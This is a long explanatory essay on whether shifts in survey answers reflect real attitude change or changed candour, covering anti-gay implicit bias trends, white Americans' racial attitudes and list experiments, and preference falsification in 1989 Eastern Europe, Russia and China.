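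If people have come to like gay people less, both their stated answers and their scores on implicit tests, which measure how quickly they sort words, should change. If they have only become more candid about their dislike, their stated answers should change but their implicit scores should not, because a weaker norm against expressing dislike gives them no reason to sort words faster or slower.

### Both measures fell until 2020

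The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji have followed both measures for years using Project Implicit, a public website where volunteers take IATs. The volunteers also state their preference on a seven-point scale, which for sexuality runs from −3 (a strong preference for gay people) to +3 (a strong preference for straight people). The first study used data from 2004 to 2016. Stated anti-gay bias fell by 49% and implicit bias by 33%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Implicit Attitudes Can Change Over the Long Term*, and implicit bias fell in every generation. Many psychologists had assumed that implicit attitudes changed very slowly, if at all.

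*Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) reports that implicit anti-gay bias in the United States continued to fall, for a total drop of 64% between 2007 and 2020. Bias also fell elsewhere. *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* (Yates, 2025) reports that in data from 33 other countries, stated bias about sexuality fell by 43% and implicit bias by 36% between 2009 and 2019.

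Implicit bias does not always fall when stated bias does. Between 2007 and 2024, stated bias about age, disability and body weight fell by 33% to 42%, but implicit bias on these subjects stayed almost level or rose. This could mean that people had only become more polite, or that they sincerely rejected a prejudice that still affected their quick reactions. By contrast, stated and implicit bias about sexuality each fell by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. This is further evidence that the growth in acceptance before 2022 was more than a change in what people were willing to say.

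### What changed from 2021 to 2024

The 2026 paper adds 2.5 million American respondents from 2021 to 2024, across seven subjects. Average bias, both stated and implicit, rose on every subject. For sexuality, stated bias rose by 10% and implicit bias by 9%. Forecasts based on the earlier data were for stated bias to reach neutrality and implicit bias to fall by another 44%.

The percentages make the change in the average sound bigger than it was. Bias was already close to zero, and each measure rose by only about 0.01. That reversed about a fiftieth of the earlier fall in stated bias and a twentieth of the fall in implicit bias. In 94% of the months, stated bias also stayed within the range to which the forecast had assigned an 80% probability. It is safer to say that the decline in average bias stopped than that it went into reverse. The changes within groups were much larger:

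| Bias about sexuality | Stated, 2021 | Stated, 2024 | Implicit, 2021 | Implicit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Conservatives | 0.82 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Liberals | −0.38 | −0.45 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Under 20 | −0.17 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Over 40 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Conservatives became more biased on both the implicit and explicit measures, while liberals held steady on the implicit measure and stated a stronger preference for gay people. Gallup found a similar split between Republicans and Democrats. Conservatives' implicit bias scores rose by 17%, so a change in candour alone does not explain the data.

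Changed expression may still be part of the explanation. Conservatives' stated bias rose by about 0.23 of the whole sample's standard deviation, and their implicit bias by about 0.12. Noise in the IAT could account for some of that difference, but the two measures had fallen at a similar pace during the long decline. The gap is widest among young conservative men, whose stated bias rose by 0.27 points and whose implicit bias rose by only 0.03. In 2021 they already had the same implicit score as older conservative men, 0.42, but a much higher stated bias, 1.30 against 0.85. Either they hold their views more strongly than older men with similar associations, or they feel freer to state them.

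Stated anti-gay bias was higher in months when Americans made more Google searches about "sexual grooming", a phrase that opponents of gay rights use to accuse gay people of recruiting children. The correlation was 0.33. Implicit bias showed no such link, which also suggests a change in expression. The evidence is weak because it rests on only four years of monthly figures.

The argument over transgender rights might also have changed what people think of when asked about gay people. The share of Republicans who told Gallup that changing one's gender is morally acceptable fell from 22% in 2021 to 5% in 2026. In the Project Implicit data, anti-gay and anti-transgender bias tended to rise in the same months. But Charlesworth and colleagues found no sign that anti-transgender bias rose first and spread to attitudes about gay people.

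### The order in which the measures turned

Charlesworth and colleagues dated the reversals by dividing each series into segments with different slopes and finding the months where the segments meet. Implicit bias reversed direction between April and August 2020 for five of the six topics with data going back to 2007. Stated bias about race, skin tone, disability and weight reversed about a year later, between April and December 2021.

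On those four subjects, the order of the changes counts against the idea that people merely began to admit old prejudices. If they had, their stated answers should have changed before their reaction times, or without any change in reaction times. For sexuality, however, the two measures turned within a month of each other, in the middle of 2020, so their order is little help in explaining the change in attitudes toward gay people. The argument that those attitudes really changed has to rest on the fact that implicit scores rose at all.

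The dates are tentative because this part of the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers looked for turning points without having predicted them. Mid-2020 was also an unusual time, with a pandemic and nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd. *The Effects of the 2020 BLM Protests on Racial Bias* found that implicit racial bias dropped when the protests began and then climbed, so part of the later rise in racial bias may have been a rebound. Republican support for same-sex marriage was still at its highest in 2021 and 2022, at least a year after both measures of anti-gay bias had begun to rise. People may like a group less without wanting to take away its rights, or their opinions about the law may take longer to change.

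### Whose associations the test measures

Psychologists disagree about what an average IAT score represents. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) argue in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* that the average is most informative about people's surroundings, which make some associations easier to call to mind than others. They cite a study of 18 university campuses in which individuals' scores on two occasions correlated at only 0.25, while the campus averages correlated at 0.72.

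If they are right, implicit bias scores could rise with no change in anyone's opinion. When a norm weakens and opponents of gay rights speak more freely, everyone hears more hostility towards gay people, and hostile associations come to mind faster. Implicit bias should then rise after public speech becomes more hostile. The turning points for sexuality are too close together to rule this out, and hostile speech could have spread in politics or online before it appeared in answers on the website.

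Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, defend the more traditional view that the IAT measures individuals, though with a lot of error. Errors cancel out in a large group, which would explain why averages are stable when individual scores are not. On this view, a rising average means that the associations in people's minds have changed, and the test of candour works as intended. Payne and colleagues reply that the two accounts make the same predictions about these data. If so, more trend data of the same kind will not show which account is right.

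Other critics doubt that the IAT reveals anything that people would not say if asked. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, argues that it measures mostly the same attitudes as self-reports, only less accurately. Corneille and Gawronski (2024), in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, think that asking people is usually better. This criticism weakens any claim that flat implicit scores on age or weight expose a hidden prejudice, because the gap between those scores and self-reports could be measurement error. It weakens the result on sexuality less, because two imperfect measures of the same attitude rose together among conservatives, and people can adjust their IAT scores less easily than their self-reports.

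### Who visits the website

Project Implicit does not draw a random sample. The people who took its sexuality test between 2007 and 2024 had an average age of 28, and 66% were women, 54% were liberal and 19% were conservative. A sample with more conservatives would probably have shown a larger average rise in bias.

A change in who visits the site could also create a false trend. Charlesworth and colleagues therefore weighted each period's respondents to the same mix of gender, race, education, age and politics, and the trends looked similar with and without the weights. The trends also held among first-time IAT takers, among visitors sent by a school or employer, and among those who had heard about the site by word of mouth. These checks make a sampling explanation less likely, but weighting can correct only for traits that the website records. If moderate conservatives had stopped calling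 themselves conservative, for instance, the remaining conservatives would look more biased even if nobody's views had changed.

### Younger people moved most

Until 2020, younger respondents had generally been losing their biases fastest. From 2021 to 2024, their anti-gay bias rose faster than older people's on both measures, as the table shows. Younger respondents were still less biased than people over 40, but the gap in stated bias narrowed from 0.41 points to 0.28.

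It is not clear which young people account for this. Young liberals moved slightly in favour of gay people on both measures, and young conservatives are too few to have raised the average so much alone. Young centrists would have had to move about half a point against gay people on the stated scale, more than the conservatives did, unless the weighting missed a change in who took the test.

Large surveys with broader samples also suggest a change among the young. The Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI, 2026) reports that support for same-sex marriage has grown steadily in older age groups but not among Americans under 30. The institute surveyed more than 22,000 adults in 2025, according to The Advocate. DNA Magazine reports that 70% of 18- to 29-year-olds supported laws against anti-LGBTQ discrimination, down from 80% in 2015, and that support among young Republicans had fallen from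 74% to 50%.

These comparisons are mostly between different people. Anyone under 20 at the end of 2024 was under 16 at the start of 2021, and nearly everyone aged 18 to 29 in 2015 had left that age group by 2025. The young people of 2015 may not have changed their minds. Charlesworth and colleagues checked for cohort replacement by grouping respondents by year of birth, and reached the same conclusions as when they grouped them by age. But their youngest group, born after 1997, also gained new members each year as teenagers became old enough to take the test.

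Young people are still more accepting of gay people than old people are, so generational replacement still favours acceptance, but it will do so more slowly if the gap between them keeps shrinking. Forecasts that acceptance will keep rising as older generations die usually assume that each new generation will be at least as accepting as the one before, which the recent data contradict.

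## White Americans' answers about race

White Americans' answers about race changed even more than Americans' answers about same-sex marriage, though over half a century rather than a quarter. In 1942 the National Opinion Research Center ran the first national survey of white attitudes toward Black people, and 30% of white respondents thought Black and white students should go to the same schools. *American Attitudes toward Race Relations* (Smith and Sheatsley) reports that this share rose to just over 60% in 1963 and 90% in 1984, and *Racial Attitudes and Relations at the Close of the Twentieth Century* (Bobo, 2001) reports that it had reached 96% by 1995. Support for giving Black people an equal chance at jobs rose similarly, from 45% of whites in 1944 to 97% in 1972, according to HumanProgress' *Declining Racist Attitudes*.

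Acceptance of interracial marriage came later. Gallup found that approval of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% of American adults in 1958 to 94% in 2021. In 1990, 23 years after the Supreme Court struck down laws against such marriages, one in five white Americans still supported such laws.

Cohort replacement caused part of the change, since each new generation was more tolerant than the one before. But some of the change happened too fast for cohort replacement to explain. On five questions, white southerners gave an average of 1.47 tolerant answers in 1970 and 2.17 in 1972. Many of them must have changed either their minds or what they told interviewers within those two years.

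### Principles and policies

Support for policies to achieve racial equality changed much less than support for the principle. In 1983, about nine in ten white Americans opposed separate schools, but fewer than a quarter favoured busing, sending children to schools in other districts to mix Black and white pupils. Only 6% of whites objected to sending their child to a school with a few Black pupils, but 26% objected if half the pupils were Black and 62% if most were. *Trends in Racial Attitudes* (Krysan and Moberg, 2016) reports that white support for preferential hiring and for spending on programmes to help Black people peaked in the 1960s and 1970s, then stayed low and roughly level from the 1980s on. Researchers call the difference between support for equality in principle and support for policies to achieve it the principle-implementation gap.

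The gap made many of them suspect that white people had learned what to say without changing their views. Endorsing integrated schools is an easy way to show an interviewer that one is not a bigot, whereas busing might affect one's own children. If respondents endorsed integration only to be polite, support for the principle would rise while support for the policies stayed flat, which is what happened. Krysan and Moberg accept that changed norms may account for some of the trend, but add that a new norm about what one may say to an interviewer is itself a change in the country's racial climate.

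But a parent can sincerely want integrated schools and still object to a long bus ride, so the gap doesn't show that anyone lied. To detect concealment, researchers had to change who was listening or make it impossible for the listener to know a respondent's answer.

### The race of the interviewer

In Detroit in 1971, researchers randomly assigned white respondents to a Black or a white interviewer, who asked whether they would mind if a relative married a Black person. Of those with a Black interviewer, 72% said they would not mind, compared with 26% of those with a white interviewer. The interviewer's race alone changed the result by 46 points, more than support for same-sex marriage rose from 1996 to 2022.

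Some respondents may have expressed tolerance out of politeness, but the 26% figure could also be too low. Stark, van Maaren and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Impact of Social Desirability Pressures on Whites’ Endorsement of Racial Stereotypes* that white people in Detroit may have thought other whites disapproved of intermarriage, and hidden their tolerance from white interviewers. The experiment showed that many people adjusted their answers, but not which answers were honest. Later studies found the same kind of effect on only some questions about race.

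Another experiment from 1971 is easier to interpret. Researchers convinced some white undergraduates that a machine could detect their true attitudes from their physical responses. These students attributed more derogatory traits to Black people than students who answered aloud without the machine. The second group was therefore hiding some of its prejudice, unless the machine made the first group nervous enough to overstate theirs.

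The pressure can also change over time, even if the same kind of interviewer asks the same question every year. Krysan and Moberg raise this possibility about Black respondents, most of whom speak to white interviewers in national surveys and tend to give them more conservative answers on some questions. As white Americans became less inclined to believe that discrimination persists, Black respondents may have become more guarded with white interviewers, which could explain part of an apparent conservative trend in their answers. White respondents' ideas of what a white interviewer wanted to hear could also have changed between 1942 and 1995.

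### A list experiment in the South

By the 1990s, two decades of surveys had suggested that white Southerners in a "new South" held much the same racial attitudes as other white Americans. *Racial Attitudes and the "New South"* (Kuklinski, Cobb and Gilens, 1997) tested this with a list experiment from the 1991 National Race and Politics Survey. Interviewers read a control group three things that might make people angry or upset: a higher federal tax on gasoline, million-dollar salaries for athletes, and corporations polluting the environment. A second group heard the same three and "a black family moving next door to you".

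| Average number of upsetting items | White South | Rest of the country |
|---|---|---|
| Three items | 1.95 | 2.28 |
| Four items | 2.37 | 2.24 |
| Difference | 0.42 | −0.04 |

The subtraction implies that a Black family moving in next door would upset 42% of white southerners and almost no other white Americans. *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai 2012) puts the standard error for the whole sample at 5 points. If about a quarter of the respondents were southerners, the standard error would be roughly 10 points in the South and 6 elsewhere. The southern figure could then be anywhere from 22% to 62%, but chance would be very unlikely to explain the regional difference.

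The method may have missed some prejudice outside the South because of the items on its list. The control group there was upset by an average of 2.28 of the three harmless items, so at least 28% of the group must have been upset by all three. A prejudiced person who was upset by all three would have to answer "four" and reveal their prejudice, so some may have said "three". *Social Desirability Strategies*, a teaching text on survey methods, suggests that few people would object to both gasoline taxes and pollution, but this average shows that many did.

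White southerners may also have been older or less educated than other whites, as Kuklinski and colleagues acknowledged in a passage that Blair and Imai quote in *List Experiments*. That would change the explanation of the regional difference, but the prejudice would be just as real. Ordinary surveys had also shown a difference between the regions. On the scale of five questions, white southerners still averaged 3.02 in 1984, compared with 3.70 for other whites.

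Combined, the estimates for the two regions imply that a Black neighbour would upset about 7% or 8% of white Americans. Even if all of them had denied it when asked directly, a national poll would have been wrong by only 7 or 8 points. Measured support for integrated schools rose by 66 points. Concealment on the scale Kuklinski and colleagues found could therefore have seriously distorted survey results for the South while having little effect on the national trend.

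Ebony's *As America Becomes Less White, Whites Become More Anxious* reports on a later telephone survey in which 16% of white southerners said that an America that was not mostly white would bother them when asked directly, compared with 42% when the same question was asked indirectly. Among white born-again Protestants, the figures were 15% and 50%. These gaps are much larger than those in most list experiments on race.

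### Signs of candour

Blair and colleagues pooled nine list experiments on racial prejudice. Reported prejudice was about 4 points higher when people were asked directly than when they answered through the list, the opposite of what concealment would produce. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* gives a corrected 95% interval that runs from 2.4 points of underreporting to 9.5 points of overreporting, so there may be no bias.

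Few people have an obvious reason to pretend to be racist. Blair and colleagues suggest that respondents either hold the views they report or do not trust the list to conceal their answers. If they do not trust the list, it would miss prejudice that direct questions also miss.

In a 1994 survey included in the nine experiments, white respondents admitted to about 10 points more prejudice when asked directly than through the list on interracial dating and a Black family moving in next door, but about 10 points less on policy questions. If those differences are real, respondents were more guarded about affirmative action than about Black neighbours, the reverse of what the principle-implementation gap had led researchers to suspect. Blair and Imai report that 6.5% did not answer the direct question on affirmative action, while everyone answered the list version.

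In interviews for the 1990 General Social Survey, 54% of white respondents rated Black people as less intelligent than white people and 62% rated them as lazier, according to Bobo. A norm against expressing prejudice plainly did not stop these respondents from giving negative answers, though rating two groups on a scale may feel less offensive than agreeing with an insult.

Stark and colleagues tested whether people would express these stereotypes more often in private. Before the 2008 election, 1,009 white respondents typed their ratings into a laptop, unseen by the interviewer. After the election, they gave their ratings aloud. In private, 49.3% rated white people as more hardworking than Black people, compared with 45.0% aloud. For intelligence, the shares were 44.0% and 39.7%.

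Even these gaps of about 4 points probably overstate how much respondents concealed, because Barack Obama's victory came between the two interviews. In a separate panel study, 12,871 white respondents answered privately both before and after the election. The share who rated white people higher fell by 3.4 points for hard work and 1.8 points for intelligence. Subtracting these changes leaves gaps attributable to privacy of about 1 point for hard work and 2.4 points for intelligence, although the two studies used different scales.

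People were also more likely to rate white people as lazier than Black people when they answered privately (8.5%) than when they answered aloud (3.2%). Greater honesty about anti-Black prejudice would not explain this difference. Stark and colleagues suggest that people may have answered more carelessly when nobody was watching. The spoken ratings also predicted related attitudes, such as feelings about a Black president, at least as well as the private ratings did.

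### Polls and votes for Black candidates

The share of white Americans who said they would vote for a Black presidential candidate rose from 37% in 1958 to 95% in 1997, according to HumanProgress. Elections can test such statements. In 1989 Douglas Wilder, a Black Democrat, led comfortably in late polls for governor of Virginia but won by less than half a percentage point. Many observers concluded that some white voters had lied to pollsters.

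The political scientist Daniel Hopkins compared polls with results in 180 elections for governor and senator from 1989 to 2006. Polls overstated support for Black candidates only until the early 1990s, and this gap did not return in the 2008 presidential election. He also showed that polls tend to exaggerate any front-runner's support, which can make the gap look larger than it was.

The gap may have disappeared because fewer white voters objected to Black candidates, or because those who objected no longer hid how they would vote. Its disappearance does not by itself show that prejudice fell, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the norm against racism was making white respondents less and less honest with pollsters. If polls overstated white support for Black candidates in 1989 and stopped doing so later, true support rose by more than the polls showed.

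### What opposition to a policy means

Most of the academic argument about race policy is about why some white Americans oppose it, rather than whether they answer surveys honestly. In 1997, the psychologist David Sears and colleagues concluded that racism was a main source of white opposition to policies that target race, and that racism extended well beyond a few open bigots. The same year, Paul Sniderman and Edward Carmines called it "simply wrong" to treat prejudice as a primary source of opposition to affirmative action, and argued that people mostly object to unequal treatment.

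Two white respondents may oppose preferential hiring of Black people for different reasons, one because they oppose preferences for any group and the other because they dislike Black people. Both answers are sincere, so a list experiment would count both respondents as opponents, and both would vote the same way in a secret ballot. Making people more candid therefore cannot settle the dispute over which attitude the answer measures. In terms of measurement invariance, the question does not relate to prejudice in the same way for everyone.

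Some evidence supports Sniderman and Carmines. In 1984, 32% of white Americans wanted the government to spend more on improving conditions for Black people, and 19% wanted it to spend less. But on a question about special treatment, 35% chose the most opposed answer and only 7% chose the most favourable. Bobo notes that most white people support job training and outreach for minorities, but that both Black and white Americans reject quotas.

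Other evidence shows that prejudice affects answers in particular settings. In a 1994 survey experiment in Lexington, Kentucky, white respondents' stereotypes strongly predicted how harshly they judged a Black carjacking suspect, but not a Black embezzler. The same stereotypes predicted support for punishment but not views on crime prevention. How strongly a policy question measures prejudice may therefore depend on what it makes respondents think of.

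*Emotional Substrates of White Racial Attitudes* (2012) calls statistical tests of this question inconclusive because measures of old-fashioned racism, subtler racial resentment and race-neutral values correlate with one another and with policy views. People may also sincerely believe in a principle that attracts them because of prejudice, and promising them privacy would not reveal its influence.

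This uncertainty makes the flat trend in policy support weak evidence about whether white Americans sincerely supported the principle. Prejudice could have fallen while principled objections kept opposition to the policies high, or people could have remained prejudiced and justified their opposition with more respectable arguments.

### White attitudes since 2008

In the 2010s, answers about policy also began to change, mainly among Democrats. *The Polarization of White Racial Attitudes and Support for Racial Equality* reports that white Democrats' support for policies promoting racial equality rose markedly and at times rivalled that of Black Americans. Resentment and opposition persisted among other white people.

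Repeated interviews suggest that the shift in white Americans' answers about race was not only a result of people changing parties. The Voter Study Group's *Racing Apart* (2021) found that white Americans' views of Donald Trump in 2016 strongly predicted how their answers shifted by 2020. The comparison uses people's 2016 views, so later party switching cannot have produced this result. Trump's opponents may have changed their minds about race, or they may have started giving more liberal answers to show which side they were on. White Democrats now face social pressure over their answers about policy as well as principle, so researchers can no longer avoid that pressure by asking about policy.

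Votes are a useful check on survey answers. Mikkelborg, in *White Democrats’ Growing Support for Black Politicians*, finds that more majority-white districts elected Black members of Congress as white Democrats' racial attitudes became more liberal. This suggests that more changed than white Democrats' answers to pollsters. However, a general-election vote for a Black Democrat is also a vote for the party, so primaries are a better test.

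Opinion on policing and the Black Lives Matter movement shifted sharply after police killed George Floyd in 2020, then mostly shifted back, leaving the parties further apart. Democracy Fund's *Pushed and Pulled* reports that racial equality became less important to voters during Joe Biden's presidency. Implicit racial bias also rose among Project Implicit's volunteers after 2021, so greater candour probably does not fully explain the recent turn in survey answers.

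## Eastern Europe in 1989 and surveys under authoritarian rule

Americans' answers about race and marriage changed over decades. In Eastern Europe in 1989, people who had seemed loyal to communist governments for forty years turned against them in public within months, and in Czechoslovakia within weeks. According to The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did*, the Polish opposition party Solidarity won a decisive election victory that summer, the Berlin Wall fell on 9 November, and students in Prague began demonstrating little more than a week later. By the end of the month, one-party rule in Czechoslovakia was over. *Civil Resistance in the East European and Soviet Revolutions* (Roberts, 1991) notes that the crowds mostly avoided violence. 1989 looks like the clearest case of changed expression, because one generation can't replace another in a few weeks and millions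 of people rarely rethink their politics that fast.

Few Germans expected the peaceful revolution in East Germany or the reunification that followed. In 1989, 6% of West Germans "absolutely" expected a united Germany in the foreseeable future and another 17% thought it probable, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*. Early in 1990, the Allensbach Institute asked East Germans whether they had expected a peaceful revolution a year before. Only 5% said yes, and about three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise. Even 5% may be too high, because people tend to remember having expected an outcome once they know it.

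### Kuran's thresholds

In a 1987 article on preference falsification, Timur Kuran argued that a policy most people dislike can look popular if they are afraid to say so. In April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell, he extended the idea to revolutions in *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989). The paper begins with three revolutions that came as surprises: the French Revolution, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79. Early in 1917, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would not live to see revolution in Russia. The CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure 16 months before the monarchy ended.

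In Kuran's model, everyone publicly sides with either the government or the opposition. A person's private preference, x, is the position they would take in a secret ballot, from 0 for the government's programme to 1 for the opposition's. If they expect a share S of the population to side openly with the opposition, they join it when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F and f are the personal rewards, minus punishments, for siding with the opposition and with the government, and each grows with the size of the side it rewards. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which increases as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. The benefits of a new government do not appear because one person's choice has almost no effect on who governs. As S grows, the left side rises and the right side falls, so each person has a threshold, the amount of visible opposition at which they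 will join in. People who hate the government have lower thresholds than people who mildly dislike it, because they lose more of the satisfaction of being honest by staying silent.

Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the theory to Eastern Europe. Kuran's best-known illustration is a society of ten people, each with a threshold expressed as a percentage of the population:

| Thresholds of the ten people | Public opposition settles at |
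|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 person |
| 0, **10**, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 people |
| 0, **10**, **30**, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 2 people |

In the first row, one person opposes the government whatever anyone else does, which puts public opposition at 10%. Everyone else will join only if opposition reaches at least 20%, so no one does. Then the second person has a bad experience at a government ministry, and her threshold falls from 20 to 10. She joins, which raises opposition to 20%. That is enough for the third person, who raises it to 30%, and so on until only the tenth person still supports the government. Of the eight people who change sides, one has come to like the government less, and the other seven have changed only what they express publicly.

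The third row differs from the second in one threshold, but the same bad experience produces only two dissidents and no revolution. The average threshold is 46 in the second row and 47 in the third, so even an accurate measure of average discontent would not show which society was about to revolt.

Kuran argued in 1989 that a rise in private discontent can prepare the ground for a revolution but cannot start one by itself. In one of his diagrams, a fifth of the population has come to favour the opposition completely, yet nobody speaks up because even these people are waiting for others to join them. The ten-person society is different because it includes someone who will protest alone, and a private change can start a revolution only if such a person exists.

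Thresholds are hard to observe in a real country, so Duffy and Lafky (2021), in *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, gave people private preferences in a laboratory. Players in each group repeatedly chose between X and Y, and everyone could see the results. A choice paid more when more players made it, and it paid at a higher rate if it matched the player's own preference. If the higher rate were double the lower one, someone in a group of ten who preferred Y would gain by switching to it once three others had. Everyone began by preferring X, and one by one their preferences changed to Y. When conformity paid well, groups were slow to start switching but finished quickly, as Kuran's theory would suggest. In rare cases, a group stayed with X even after every member preferred Y.

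### What East Europeans thought before 1989

Whether this mechanism explains 1989 depends on what people privately thought before that autumn, and the evidence is patchy. *Now out of Never* cites surveys that asked travellers to the West from five communist countries how they would vote in a free election. Communist parties did badly, but these travellers may have been unusually discontented. Poland's election is better evidence, because voters cast secret ballots months before the Wall fell. However, Solidarity had led strikes the year before, so the result is weaker evidence about countries where most opponents had kept quiet.

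East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research, in Leipzig, surveyed young people anonymously, and the government kept the results secret. The surveys found more doubt about socialism than people voiced in public, but also considerable belief, which held roughly steady until 1985 and then collapsed. So young East Germans seem to have changed their minds over about four years. The revolution itself was fast because many of them then changed what they said and did in public within a few weeks.

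A more basic objection is that researchers infer private preferences after the event. Kurzman (2011), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, observes that explanations of revolt depend on inner states, such as frustration, that researchers see only in the aggregate, if at all. They risk treating the revolution as proof of the hidden discontent that is supposed to explain it. Later testimony is little help because, as Kuran himself argues, people who had been content with a regime have reason to claim after it falls that they always opposed it. Some East Europeans may also have changed their minds during the demonstrations, on seeing how many others were marching, and researchers could not use their later recollections to distinguish them from people who had been hiding their views for years.

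The rewards in Kuran's model are open to question too. In *The 'Velvet Revolution' and the Limits of Rational Choice Models*, Saxonberg (1999) notes that demonstrations in Czechoslovakia took place after working hours and that organised marches from workplaces were rare. Nobody could check who had stayed at home or punish them for it, so it is unlikely that many Czechoslovaks joined to please the opposition. They could still have joined because a bigger crowd made arrest less likely.

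### Support for Putin

Surveys taken while a government is still in power avoid the problem of hindsight, but respondents have more reason to be afraid. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2022) noted in a memo, *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?*, that Vladimir Putin's apparent popularity in polls rose after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In 2024, the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, found that 85–87% approved of his activities, according to IStories (2024).

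The same researchers had tested the sincerity of such answers with list experiments in 2015. Respondents reported how many politicians on a list they supported, and for a random half of them the list also included Putin. The experiments yielded an estimate of about 80% support for him, compared with 87% when interviewers asked directly. In their summary for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, the researchers recall concluding that his high ratings mostly reflected sincere support.

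Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues repeated the experiments between late 2020 and mid-2022, including the first months of the full-scale war. Their full article on these surveys, also called *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, reports that the lists, taken at face value, put Putin's approval 10 to 20 points lower than opinion polls did. That would mean concealment had grown by 3 to 13 points since 2015, enough to distort a trend in his approval.

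But the researchers also ran placebo experiments, in which they added an item people had little reason to lie about. The estimates from these lists were also too low. Gehlbach and colleagues call this *artificial deflation*, a tendency for a longer list to lower people's counts whatever the extra item is. If adding any item made people report 0.1 fewer items on average, the estimate of Putin's support would be 10 points too low even if everyone were honest. Researchers could use the placebo shortfall to correct the estimate, but only by assuming that the shortfall is the same for Putin. The later surveys therefore leave his true support much more uncertain than it seemed in 2015, and they cannot show whether the invasion made Russians more guarded.

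### Support for the government in China

The estimated gaps in China are larger. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick ran list experiments on support for the Chinese Communist Party. According to USC Dornsife, where they work, direct questions overstated support by up to 28.5 points. The list experiments estimated support at 50% to 70%, compared with about 90% in conventional surveys. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments in a web survey, using standard questions about regime support, and found that people systematically overreported it.

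Another design, used in *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020), compares how often people skip questions about the regime with how often they skip harmless political ones. This can detect people who stay silent but not people who lie. The article also cites experiments in which Chinese respondents did not give more politically correct answers after learning that a survey was affiliated with the Communist Party. They may not have feared the party, or they may have already assumed that it could see their answers.

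Some respondents may give approved answers without trying to hide anything. China Leadership Monitor raises the concern that Chinese citizens who have sat exams on party ideology may treat a survey as another test with right and wrong answers. They may recite the right answer without comparing it with a private opinion, or without having formed one.

None of these designs shows how concealment changes over time, but researchers were able to study this because a major political purge in Shanghai in 2006 happened to coincide with a nationwide survey. They combined several questions into one measure of expressed support and another meant to capture actual support. After the purge, expressed support in Shanghai rose sharply while actual support fell. The two diverged most among people who had access to other sources of information but were vulnerable to state punishment.

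If the second measure is sound, a poll that asked directly would have shown support rising when it had fallen. This false trend appears when sensitivity bias grows by more than true support falls. But the measure of actual support is itself an index built from survey answers, and people frightened by a purge might have changed those answers too.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Blair and colleagues pooled 21 list experiments in which researchers expected people to exaggerate their support for authoritarian regimes. Direct questions overstated support by 14.2 points on average, one of the larger biases in their analysis. The corrected 50% predictive interval in *Errata* runs from 4.5 to 23.9 points, so the true bias in a new study of the same kind would have an even chance of falling outside that range. The range includes the 7-point estimate for Putin in 2015 but not the highest Chinese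 estimate.

Some of this variation must be real, because punishment for dissent is more likely in some countries and years than in others, and respondents differ in whether they think the government will see their answers. Sampling noise adds to the spread.

Artificial deflation could account for part of the average as well as the spread. When the sensitive item is support for a government, a list estimate that is too low looks like hidden opposition. When the item is criticism of the government, which people hide by denying it, the same error makes concealment look smaller than it is. Across all topics, Blair and colleagues found a bias of 12 points where researchers had expected overreporting but only minus 3.5 where they had expected underreporting. If longer lists lowered every estimate by 4 points, the corrected figures would be 8 and minus 7.5, nearly equal in size. The 14.2 points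 for authoritarian regimes would become about 10. The 4 points are a guess, and nobody has shown that the same deflation affects every list, but if it were common, one would expect lopsided averages like these.

List experiments can also err in the opposite direction, by understating hidden opposition. Many Chinese respondents worry about government surveillance even when a list hides their individual answers, according to USC Dornsife. If they do not trust the list, they may falsely claim support there too, and the experiment will not detect the concealment. Because deflation has the opposite effect, the size of the gap between direct and list-based estimates of support is weak evidence of whether respondents are sincere or afraid.

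### When the public version becomes the private one

People can change what they support when they see what others support. In framing experiments in four Russian surveys, researchers changed how many people supported Putin by varying what respondents learned about his popularity. List experiments indicated that the changes were sincere. So a government that looks popular because people are afraid can gain some real supporters.

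Kuran's 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, describes a slower version of this process. Nobody can investigate every issue alone, so people base most of their private opinions on what they hear others say. People who hide their dislike of an institution must also hide their reasons, or the pretence will fail. The objections disappear from public discussion, and the next generation grows up without hearing them. The parents' change in expression thus changes their children's values, and the children sincerely support the institution because they know of no alternative and no reason to want one.

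A series of direct survey questions would miss a shift in private opinion toward what people already say in public. Suppose 90% of people say they support an institution but only 50% do, and over two generations the true figure rises to 90%. The surveys would show 90% throughout. List experiments would show the gap closing, but a researcher might take that as a sign that people had become more candid.

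Eastern Europe is a partial test of the claim. Forty years of official praise did not make people love their governments, but Kuran argues that many who despised their leaders still believed in socialism and blamed its failures on corruption. Until Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms of the 1980s, most dissidents also favoured some form of socialism. Kuran expects public discussion to shape private opinion most where people have little experience of their own, and East Europeans experienced shortages daily.

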